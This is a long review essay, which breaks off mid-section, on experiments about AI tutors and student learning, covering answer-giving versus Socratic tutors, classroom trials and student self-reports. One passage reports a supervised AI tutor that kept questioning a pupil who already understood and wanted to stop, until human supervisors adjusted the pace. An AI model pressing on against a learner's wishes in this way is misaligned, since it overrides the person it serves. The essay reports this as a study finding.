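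Skipping may also measure something less lasting than persistence. A participant who gets answers on demand and then loses them without explanation may be annoyed, and because the fee is fixed, she can skip problems to finish sooner for the same pay. In the second experiment, the no-AI group also lost a sidebar, which was meant to make the change equally abrupt for everyone, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so they lost nothing they needed. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect would last an hour, let alone build up over months of homework.

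They suggest two ways it might build up. People who get used to answers in seconds may start to find ordinary effort slow, which makes them more likely to ask for the next answer too. They also miss out on getting through something hard, so they never learn what they can do alone. Both ideas are plausible, but 15-minute experiments can't test them.

What participants asked the AI for seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% in the no-AI group. They also skipped more problems. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this is weak evidence that hints are better. The 37 people who had GPT-5 and didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems. Their experience was much like that of the no-AI group, so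 their 12-point advantage must be due to luck or to differences that existed beforehand. All the groups had done about equally well on the three easy screening problems, which evidently didn't detect any such differences. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less interested from the start.

A lower score also doesn't prove that the AI damaged anybody's ability. The no-AI group had just solved, or tried to solve, 11 similar problems by themselves, while many in the AI group had solved few or none. That missed practice could account for the whole gap in fractions. It is a less obvious explanation for the gap in reading, since nobody's reading improves much over five passages.

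### When ordinary ChatGPT helped

Using a ready-made chatbot doesn't always lower later scores. Contractor and Reyes let some undergraduates use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, and those students did better on later tests taken without it. In the July 2026 version of the paper, their lead was 6.7 percentage points immediately afterward and 5.1 points a week later (7.2 and 3.9 in another version). Nearly everyone who used AI used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, with no teaching instructions.

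The trials differ in what the AI took over. In Turkey, GPT Base did the problem solving that the exam tested. Contractor and Reyes's students had to both read about a topic such as carbon capture and write 500 words, and the tests covered facts and mechanisms. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. An AI that drafts the paragraphs may therefore leave students more time for the part of the task that the test measures.

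That can't be the full story, because when the students wrote a second essay a week later without AI, graders rated their essays higher than the others' for style and for relevance to the question. If they had missed out on practice by handing over the first essay, they should have done worse. Perhaps one essay is too little practice to make a difference. Using AI with unfamiliar material doesn't guarantee a gain either. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant scored substantially worse than others on a test without it.

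The researchers used ChatGPT logs to class 49% of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, and 32% as having it do the work, mostly by asking for drafts. Students who asked for explanations kept their test gains a week later, while those who asked for drafts wrote better essays with AI but lost that advantage when they wrote alone. As with Liu's hint-seekers, these students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Access to AI also led to more rule-breaking on the first test, which could explain a modest part of the gain on that test.

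Contractor and Reyes then compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI generally makes students learn less. But in many of those experiments, designers had restricted or adapted the tutors for teaching. Losses tended to occur where the AI could do the practice for the student, as GPT Base could in Turkey.

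Using AI sometimes has little effect on grades. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor who blogs as rojasc describes a semester-long comparison in his own course. The AI section had no clear grade advantage, but its students reported spending less time on the course outside class, attended more, and rated the instructor higher. He concludes that they achieved similar grades with less effort. If so, that is a benefit, and it counts against any general claim that saved effort means lost learning. He also notes that the AI section scored higher on nearly every measure, so the lack of a clear advantage may partly reflect small numbers. A few strong students can easily skew a comparison between sections of one course, and course grades measure learning less precisely than an unassisted test.

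### Homework, over years

Trials last minutes or weeks, but people worry about what happens when students use AI for years of homework. Two studies have followed students for longer, but they did not control which students used AI.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. According to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*, the data cover nine schools with 90% of the county's secondary students, and a homework platform recorded when each student collected and handed in each assignment. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their homework time fell by 30%, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% in the high-school entrance exam and 24% in the college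 entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

The researchers obtained these figures by a method called difference-in-differences, which uses the fact that students took up AI at different times. Suppose students who start using AI in March average 70 in February's exam and 60 in June's, while students who haven't started go from 72 to 70. The first group fell by 10 points and the second by 2, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference, a loss of 8 points:

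effect = (60 − 70) − (70 − 72) = −8

This method is better than comparing users with non-users, because it doesn't matter if the users were weaker all along. But it assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI, which is most doubtful when students decide for themselves when to begin. A student who loses interest in school in March may start copying her homework from a chatbot and also stop revising, and the method would count the whole drop in her scores as an effect of the chatbot. The method also needs a comparison group. If most students had taken up AI by the end, the two-year estimates would depend on a shrinking group who hadn't.

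The size of the loss also calls for some caution. If the average exam score was 70, a 20% fall would be 14 points, which is a lot to lose by doing homework badly. Very large losses deserve the same suspicion as the very large gains in the meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues criticised.

TechBriefly's *Students who relied on AI performed worse on later exams* (2026) reports that the researchers attributed around 80% of the losses on later exams to students who completed assignments unusually quickly. Students who used AI but still spent the normal time on their homework apparently lost much less.

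*Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares kinds of problem instead of kinds of student. Its data come from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues divided the platform's problems into word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving things around on the screen. If ChatGPT changed how students work, the change should mainly affect word problems, whereas a decline in diligence or setbacks from the pandemic should affect both kinds.

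In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and fifth graders showed no detectable change. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the time spent per word problem dropped from about four minutes to less than three. The researchers suspect that this average includes some students who spend only seconds.

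Better skills, perhaps gained from a chatbot's explanations, can't explain why students became faster at word problems. The researchers used 12.2 million response times from a placement test that decides which mathematics course a new college student may take. Some students took it under supervision and others at home. At home, the time spent on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems. Under supervision, it didn't change, as it would have if students' skills had improved.

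The supervised tests also showed a loss of knowledge. Over the same period, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who was right 80% of the time, this means a drop in odds from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75% right. (FutureEd describes the same result as a fall from about 80% to about 60% correct, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%.) In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students had a chatbot open.

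This pattern is difficult to explain without AI. A change in the curriculum might make students worse at word problems, but it wouldn't make them better at the same problems when they were unsupervised. The size of the loss is less certain. The estimate rests on 6,698 answers to questions the platform picked at random, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers never saw anyone use AI, and the students whose practice times they measured weren't necessarily the ones who took the placement test. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Graph problems will also soon stop being a safe comparison, because newer AI systems can read a graph and operate a browser.

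### What students say about their own thinking

Exam scores can fall because students know less, even if they think the same way as before. A student who copied the answers to her fractions problems last month might be as curious and careful as ever. Whether AI changes habits such as reflecting on an answer is a separate question, which researchers have mostly studied by asking students about their own habits.

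Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students about trust in generative AI and reflection. A survey like this can show whether students who trust AI more also say they reflect less, but it can't establish the cause. Trust might lead students to reflect less, or students who already disliked reflecting might welcome a tool that saves them the effort. A course with too many deadlines could also both increase trust and reduce reflection.

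It also matters whether students describe themselves accurately, which seems to depend on what they are describing and who is asking. Liu's participants, who were anonymous and had permission to use AI, were fairly honest about their use of it. Of the 37 who said they hadn't used it, 31 had sent it no messages. Students whose grades are at stake may be less candid. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of relying on AI denied it. Surveys of American high-school students likewise found little change in reported cheating after ChatGPT appeared, though time spent on ALEKS word problems fell by nearly a third over much the same years.

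Students are worse at judging what they have learned when an AI supplies the answers. The Turkish students with GPT Base did not notice their loss. Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. The ratings rose by the same amount with and without AI, although the AI group did better on the test. But students who had used AI came close, on average, when asked to estimate how much it had changed their scores. So people may be able to judge the effect of a tool they have just used, even if they can't tell how much they know.

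Students' reports of their own reflection are even harder to verify. Researchers can check a claim about using ChatGPT against a log and a claim about learning against a test, but they have no record of whether a student paused to consider if an answer made sense. A student who has stopped reflecting may not notice that she has stopped. The skip button is an imperfect measure, but it records something people did.

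### Deference or saved effort?

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. It often goes together with deference, but either can occur alone. A student who pastes a chatbot's answer into her homework has offloaded the work, but she may have no opinion on whether the answer is right. Another student may defer without saving any effort if she works on a problem for ten minutes, finds that the tutor's answer differs from hers, and accepts the tutor's.

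Most of the evidence on lost learning points to saved effort as the cause. In Liu's experiments the AI's answers were correct, so participants were right to believe them, but they still did worse afterward. They would presumably have done just as badly after copying from a reliable friend. The Chinese losses were concentrated among students who rushed. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students with AI spent as long on the task as everyone else and learned more.

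The Turkish trial offers the best evidence of deference, since students copied GPT Base's answers even though it was right only 51% of the time and the practice counted toward their grades. They could still expect a higher practice score than they would have earned alone, because students with only their books averaged 28 out of 100. But they then had to take an exam without the tutor. Bastani and colleagues can't say whether students failed to see the errors or didn't care to look for them, and copying would mean that students believed the answers only if they had failed to see the errors.

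Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues call what they found "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, which does the multiplication but leaves the student to decide what to multiply. The contrast is useful, but the term covers both giving up the work and giving up the judgment, and response times can't distinguish the two. A student who answers a word problem in ten seconds may trust the chatbot completely or may just want to finish.

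An experiment could separate the effects of saved effort from those of the tutor's claim to authority by varying each independently. Half the students would have to attempt every problem before seeing the tutor's answer, and the other half would see it immediately. Within each half, some students would have a tutor that presented its answers as settled, and the rest would have one that asked them to look for mistakes. The researchers would plant errors in the tutor's answers on some topics, then give everyone an unassisted test. If saved effort harms learning, students who had to attempt the problems first should do better on the test whichever tutor they had. Any harm from the tutor's claim to authority should appear mainly on the topics with planted errors.

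## Do tutors that withhold answers teach better?

If students learn less because an AI does their practice for them, one remedy is to give the AI guardrails, which are instructions or design limits that stop it from simply giving the answer. Many tutors with guardrails also use Socratic tutoring, which means leading the student to the answer through questions. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial had guardrails, and its students did about as well in the exam as students who had only their books. The tutor prevented a loss in learning, but schools usually buy a tutor to improve learning.

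### Struggle and worked examples

The argument for withholding answers is that students learn by trying. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) argues that people learn best from a cycle of practice, errors and feedback. An explanation that comes first makes little impression, because students don't yet know which part of it they need. They find out by making a mistake. Suppose a student factors x² − 5x + 6 as (x − 1)(x − 6), multiplies it out and gets −7x in the middle. She now has a reason to care which factors of 6 add up to 5, and she will look for that when she reads an explanation.

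But struggle helps students only when they get enough support to keep them from growing frustrated, giving up or making repeated uninformed guesses, according to earlier research summarised in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026).

The argument for telling rests on cognitive load theory, which holds that working memory can handle only a few unfamiliar things at once. A beginner solving a quadratic equation has to keep track of the goal, the signs, the pairs of numbers she has already tried and the rule that if a product is zero, one of its factors must be zero. She may solve the equation but have no attention left to notice the method. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) argues on these grounds that beginners need explicit instruction.

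One form of explicit instruction is the worked example, a problem shown with every step of its solution. In algebra experiments that Sweller and Cooper published in 1985, students who had studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised solving problems themselves. The worked-example group showed no advantage on problems with a different structure.

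Worked examples stop helping as students improve. Kalyuga and co-workers named this the expertise reversal effect in 2003. Full guidance helps beginners, but it can hold back more advanced students, who would gain more from solving the problem than from reading steps they already know. Teachers can allow for this by removing the guidance gradually, which is called fading. A student might first study a complete solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, then get x² − 7x + 12 = 0 with the factors filled in and only the last step missing, and then solve x² − 8x + 15 = 0 alone.

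If this is right, a fixed rule about giving answers will suit only some students, and a tutor has to find out which kind of student it has. Socratic questions could satisfy both sides, because a good question splits a problem into parts small enough for a beginner to manage while still leaving her to do the work. A bad question gives a student who is already stuck a second problem she can't solve.

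### Four kinds of feedback

Asher and colleagues tested these ideas on 400 American adults recruited online. Candidates first tried to write an equation for a problem about a farmer who has 200 feet of fencing and wants a rectangular enclosure beside a river, with no fence on the river side. The researchers paid the 470 people who got it right a dollar and dismissed them. They gave those who got it wrong three new problems, about a fence with a gate, one with internal dividers and one made of two materials at different prices.

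All the participants had to sketch each situation and submit an equation before they saw any feedback. The researchers then gave them, at random, one of four kinds:

- the correct equation and nothing else
- the correct equation with a ready-made explanation and a diagram
- the same explanation plus, after an error, two or three sentences from an AI model about that particular error
- a chat with an AI tutor, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had instructions to withhold the answer and ask questions instead

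In the gate problem, a dog daycare uses 500 feet of fencing and leaves a 10-foot opening in one side. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then how the gate changed it. The participant removed a whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. If a participant hadn't found the equation after six replies from the tutor, the tutor gave it and explained it.

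Participants in the chat group made 206 errors and corrected 131 of them (64%) with the tutor's help. Straight after the session, everyone took a test without any help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems. A fourth had a missing side, like the farmer's fence, which the session hadn't covered. The last combined several features in one problem. The average scores were:

| Feedback | Practice-like questions | Missing side | Combined problem | Minutes of practice |
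|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Ready-made explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Explanation of own error added | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic chat | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

On the practice-like questions, the chat group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) above the average of the two groups that got explanations, a difference that is barely statistically significant. It scored 6 points above the group that got the ready-made explanation, and chance could easily produce a gap that size with about a hundred people per group.

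The advantage did not transfer to the other two questions. Scores on the missing-side question rose from 15% before the session to 64% after it, by about the same amount in every group. Part of this rise may not be due to the session, since the researchers had selected people who got that kind of question wrong, and some would have done better on a second try anyway. On the combined problem, the people who had seen only the correct answers had the highest average, although the differences could also be due to chance.

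Several of the predictions that Asher and colleagues registered in advance proved wrong. They expected the chat to require more effort without improving learning. The chat did take nearly twice as long, but participants found it less draining than the explanations (by 0.38 SD), less frustrating (0.39 SD) and more interesting (0.38 SD). The researchers also expected explanations to teach more than the bare answer, but they found no reliable difference. Participants still rated the feedback as more helpful when it came with an explanation or a chat, so a company that relied on such ratings could easily overestimate how much its explanations teach.

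That result is some evidence against the view that beginners need things explained to them, because these people were beginners and the explanations barely helped. It doesn't refute the case for worked examples, since the explanations came after people had tried a problem, whereas a worked example comes before or instead of trying.

The extra time is a bigger reason to doubt the chat's advantage. Chat users spent about six minutes longer than the other groups, who finished the same three problems in about seven minutes. With that extra time, the other groups could have done nearly three more problems with feedback, which might have taught them as much as the chat did. Asher and colleagues expect that, given equal time, the chat would still teach more to people with many gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this.

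The chat also left all the checking to the tutor, which never suggested that the participant with the dog daycare try the equation on a yard with specific dimensions. For example, a yard measuring 100 by 155 feet has a perimeter of 510 feet, so with a 10-foot gate it needs 500 feet of fencing, and the equation gives the same result.

### A tutor one click away

In Asher's experiment, the tutor stepped in after every error, but most AI tutors wait for students to ask for help. One of these is Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit learning site Khan Academy. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year test of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee.

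The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo available in a chat window. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but did not supply answers. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

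The program raised scores on the district's mathematics test by about 0.06 SD over a school year. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan prefers a larger figure, the 0.14 SD that Oreopoulos and Low calculate for a full year of active participation. Students left the remedial sessions as they improved, so the plain average includes many who no longer used the program, and adjusting for them is reasonable. But 0.14 SD is too high if students kept some benefit after they left, because the adjustment assumes they kept none.

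Neither figure is strong evidence about the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low found that each hour of practice raised scores about as much as an hour on Khan Academy without AI had in an earlier study, so the exercises alone could explain the gains.

The students hardly used Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% of them sent it at least one message, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised. In the sessions where she made a mistake, she wrote to it 17% of the time. Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages by type:

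- 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, such as a number
- 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts
- 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning
- 12.6% were low-effort replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer
- 9.3% were off the subject, including requests for jokes and for an essay on the history of pizza

The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be doing as little as possible, but a tutor that asks short questions will get brief replies. Participants in Asher's experiment replied similarly. The refusals are easier to interpret. One student demanded the answer because, she said, she had already got the question wrong and there was no point in doing it again.

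In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically when a student loaded an exercise, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Human encouragement may not be enough either. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools, where assigning human tutors to encourage children increased their use of the platform but not their achievement.

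Other tools have drawn students in more successfully. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics site that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use in the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used the site less. The study wasn't randomised, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated. Two problems a week is also a low threshold, and only 6% of students used the site for half an hour or more.

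The Khanmigo trial therefore can't show whether withholding answers works. A tutor's policy on answers makes little difference to students who never ask, and no group had a version that gave answers to compare against.

### Three right answers in a row

Students might use a tutor's explanations more if they needed them to move on. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested this in the same Tennessee district, with more than 6,000 students and a practice site called NUMI. The experiment lasted one class period, and students took a short test about a week later.

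The site randomly gave half the students an AI tutor. When these students made a mistake, the tutor took them through the solution step by step and asked them questions, while the other students were shown a worked solution. Students with the tutor could also get a hint before trying some of the problems. Separately, the site required half of all students to get three answers in a row right before moving on, a simple version of mastery learning. The rest could move on when they liked.

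The rule made students practise more. Among those without the AI tutor, it added 4.6 questions to the first exercise and raised the share who answered three in a row correctly by 29 percentage points. A week later, they did no better on the test than students who had been free to move on. The 4.6 extra questions produced only 1.2 more right answers, so much of the extra practice was probably guessing, or at least unproductive. A streak is also a poor sign of learning, because a student who keeps going long enough may get one by luck.

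The AI tutor slowed students down and they attempted fewer questions, but under the three-in-a-row rule they recovered better from mistakes. After a mistake, their next answer was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, though it took them nearly three minutes longer. Some of the advantage came from the hint before the next problem rather than the discussion of the last one. After a mistake on the first question, the hint could account for most of it.

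In the test a week later, students who had both the tutor and the rule answered 40.2% of the questions on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% for those who had the rule and worked solutions. The two groups scored about the same on material they hadn't practised. The difference of about 3 points on the exercise is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.065). But practising the exercise raised scores by only about 4 points for students with neither the tutor nor the rule, so an effect of 3 points would be respectable for a single lesson. The tutor made almost no difference for students who could move on whenever they liked.

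This is the closest the school trials come to comparing a tutor that withholds answers with one that shows them, and the result slightly favors withholding. The comparison is imperfect because, after repeated mistakes, the students with the AI alternated between guided discussions and reading the solution.

### AI tutors and human tutors

Asher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies that found an average gain of 0.32 SD from human tutoring, several times the effect of the Khanmigo program. But human tutors also meet students at a fixed time and start the conversation, which Khanmigo did not do, so the gap may be due more to that difference than to how well either of them teaches.

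One trial removed that difference. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools who worked through mathematics on the Eedi website. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the site either showed a ready-made hint about that mistake or opened a chat with a tutor. The site chose at random whether the tutor was a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

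Pupils then tried the same question again. After a ready-made hint 65.4% got it right, compared with 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 93.0% after a chat with the supervised AI. A better measure of learning is the first question of the next unit, which was on a new topic. On that question, 56.2% of pupils given hints were right, compared with 60.7% of those tutored by humans and 66.2% of those tutored by the supervised AI. The supervised AI probably did better than the human tutors here, but the difference of 5.5 points is uncertain and could plausibly range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

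The ready-made hints also left pupils to find the answer for themselves, so the trial doesn't test whether withholding answers teaches better than giving them. It does show that a conversation can be much more useful than a hint when neither gives the answer.

The human supervisors mattered too. They approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most a tiny change, such as deleting an emoji. Of the changes they made, 44.3% were to the pace of the conversation, usually because the pupil was getting exasperated. One tutor described LearnLM asking a child who had found the answer to dig deeper into why it was right, though she already understood and wanted to leave. The expertise reversal effect would predict this problem, since questions that help a confused pupil can annoy one who already understands. The good results therefore apply to Socratic tutoring supervised by a person who can cut the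 questioning short.

AI can also help human tutors withhold answers. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues describe Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to online tutors as they teach. In a randomised trial, it raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and tutors who used it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Students of weaker tutors gained the most. This fits the idea that withholding answers helps, though the suggestions may have improved the tutoring in other ways.

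### Advice on how to use a tutor

Students can also set limits for themselves. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) used ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets and exams to build a version of ChatGPT for an econometrics course at a selective Chilean university. Every student could use it.

Before the midterm exam, he sent a random third of the students three emails encouraging them to try it. The share who said they had used it rose by 11 percentage points, but their exam results did not improve. Before the final exam, he sent a new random half of the students three emails about how to use it. The emails told them to ask for step-by-step reasoning, gave them prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and encouraged them to verify the answers. This group scored 0.21 SD higher on the final, and 12 percentage points more of them passed. Their scores improved on questions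 that required written reasoning, but multiple-choice scores did not change.

The effect is large by Kraft's benchmark, which is surprising for an intervention of three emails and a reason to look at it closely. The emails raised the share of students who reported using the assistant mainly as a tutor by 10 percentage points. If those additional students accounted for the whole 0.21 SD gain, each would have improved by 0.21 ÷ 0.10 = 2.1 SD, enough to take an average student to the top 2% of the class, which is hardly believable. Many others may have used the assistant somewhat better without meeting Gallegos's threshold for using it mainly as a tutor, or the emails may have worked partly as ordinary study advice by reminding students to do practice questions. With 289 students in the comparison, chance could also have moved the estimate by about 0.1 SD.

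If the effect is even half as large as it looks, it matters for the choice between deference and autonomy. A student who would rather have the answer can get around a guardrail by opening another chatbot, but a student who asks for a hint because she knows she needs the practice has no reason to switch.

### Two university trials that seem to conflict

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Maryland reported that an AI tutor lowered students' grades by about a third of a standard deviation. A trial at 19 universities found that AI raised exam scores by nearly as much.

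The Maryland trial took place in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in subjects from English to biology. The university built a "virtual study assistant" on OpenAI's GPT-4o that drew on each course's materials. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would get the assistant for their classes. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, compares sections of the same course and finds that access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, though this result is less certain statistically. The estimated loss for students who were the first in their family to attend university was more than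 twice that for other students.

Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university has postponed a wider launch and quotes the provost as saying that the study has no clear findings. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that such a result is hard to explain. One would expect a tool that hardly anyone uses to have hardly any effect.

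A simple calculation shows how large the effect on users would have to be. If access affected only the students who used the assistant, then:

effect per user = effect of access ÷ share who used it = −0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

A loss of 2.5 SD would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Even the smaller estimate for all courses implies a loss of about 1.9 SD. For participation, the same calculation gives an implausible fall of 6 SD. About 40% of the users had only a single session, so a few minutes with a chatbot would have had to severely lower their performance for the semester.

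The loss, if it is real, must therefore have come mostly from something else. Instructors who had the assistant may have taught differently, perhaps by answering fewer questions themselves or moving activities off the course website, which would lower recorded participation without anyone studying less. An official AI tool may also have encouraged students to use ChatGPT and similar tools, which the study couldn't measure.

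Or the instructors in the two groups may have differed by chance. The trial had 2,379 students but randomised only 30 instructors, and a strict grader lowers the marks of everyone in her class. If average grades typically vary by 0.5 SD between instructors, chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 0.18 SD between two random groups of 15. Comparing instructors of the same course removes some of that variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

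Bartanen's second objection is that the trial mostly tested the effect of offering a chatbot that answers questions. Instructors could choose between a default mode that answered directly and one that guided students toward the answer, and only two instructors ended the semester in the guiding mode. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Liu, Sweet and colleagues acknowledge that their trial doesn't establish the effects of more guided tutoring.

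*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, which enrolled 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors did much more in this trial, designing their own AI tools with technical help. The tools included practice tutors, Socratic coaches, simulated clients to interview and guides to the course materials. Researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term.

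The researchers measured learning mainly with supervised, pen-and-paper exams and compared each class with earlier terms of the same class. Scores rose by 0.32 SD when each student counted equally and by 0.26 SD when each class did. The first estimate is imprecise, with plausible values from 0.06 to 0.59 SD. The researchers detected no change in engagement or satisfaction.

This is better evidence than Maryland's in two ways. An exam without AI measures learning more directly than a course grade, and comparing a class with its own past accounts for some instructors always marking strictly. But instructors knew whether they were using AI, and those who had spent weeks building a tool may have put more energy into the rest of the course as well. The scepticism about Maryland also applies here. One instructor said that some students used the tool a lot and the rest used it once. If half of the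 students in these classes used the tools seriously, and nothing else about the courses changed, each of those students would have to gain around 0.6 SD, which is possible but twice what human tutoring usually achieves.

The trials therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. One tested a chatbot that few students opened, while the other tested a range of tools that instructors had built into their teaching. Li, Bray and colleagues credit their results to the freedom they gave instructors. Maryland's instructors were also free to choose the materials and the mode, but most left the assistant on its default setting.

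The larger trial can't confirm that guardrails were responsible for its results, although most of its instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. The average class's tools served three different teaching purposes, and the researchers say they had too few classes to separate the effects of different designs. Students rarely mentioned guardrails when asked what they valued. Of the 1,414 who answered that question, 49% named practice and exam preparation, and only 2% named support for critical thinking, such as getting hints before the answer.

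### Which features made the difference?

No trial here isolates the effect of a required first attempt, though it is probably the feature teachers most often recommend. In Asher's experiment, all four groups had to attempt each problem. On NUMI, students with the AI tutor could sometimes get a hint before trying, but they also got different help afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that delaying help can also hurt learning. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a blog post, summarises an experiment in which some students could use an AI tutor throughout and others got access only later. Those with unrestricted access gradually made the tutor part of their studying. The restricted group sent a burst of questions as soon as they could and learned less effectively. The post is a second-hand account, and waiting for a tutor isn't the same as attempting a problem, because a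 student can spend the wait doing nothing.

Some trials changed a single feature. Explaining a student's particular error had no detectable benefit over giving a ready-made explanation. Requiring three right answers in a row made students practice more but didn't help them remember what they practiced. Choosing the right problem may help more than either. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a system that picked each student's next problem to suit her current level. Students who used it spent more time on the task, made more attempts, and scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam without AI. Beginners gained the most. The gain didn't depend on how much the tutor gave away.

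The Socratic chat is the most promising form of withholding in these trials, but it combines several features. Unlike the groups that got explanations, its users had another try at each problem, smaller questions, comments on their own work and an encouraging tone. Asher and colleagues point out that software without AI can make people retry a problem until they get it right, and that developers could write the smaller questions in advance for common mistakes. Comparing the chat with those simpler versions would show how much of its benefit comes from the conversation.

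## Does telling students that the tutor can be wrong make them check?

Guardrails limit how much of the reasoning a tutor does, but even a tutor that gives only hints can present each hint as certainly correct. The simplest remedy is a general warning that applies equally to every answer, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A developer could instead have the tutor express more doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong, or give students a way to check answers themselves.

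### What a confident lesson implies

Some of the best evidence on authoritative teaching comes from preschool children. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave children a new toy with several hidden functions, one of which was a squeak. An experimenter told some children that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. With others, she pretended to have just found the toy and to make it squeak by accident. The children she had taught mostly kept making the toy squeak, while the others explored it more widely.

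The taught children may have been reasoning well. If someone who knows a toy explains it and shows only one function, it probably has no others. In a third group, the experimenter gave the same lesson but broke off right after the squeak, and those children explored widely too. The taught children therefore explored less because their lesson seemed complete, not because they had seen a demonstration. A student whose tutor solves a quadratic and gives only x = 2 may likewise assume that there is no second solution. The comparison is loose, since the experiment measured how children played, not whether they noticed mistakes.

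Just telling students that a tutor is an AI may not lower their opinion of it much. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) told 27 computer science students that one of their two tutors was human and the other an AI, although the same person wrote all the replies. The students reported few consistent differences in how useful they found the feedback, but a study this small could have missed a moderate difference.

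### Warning students about a tutor that made no mistakes

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, 2026). The students practised solving pairs of linear equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Three times, a randomly chosen group saw a pop-up with a warning that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other students saw a pop-up with a request to read his messages carefully. The researchers had written all the hints in advance, without errors, so only the pop-ups differed between the groups.

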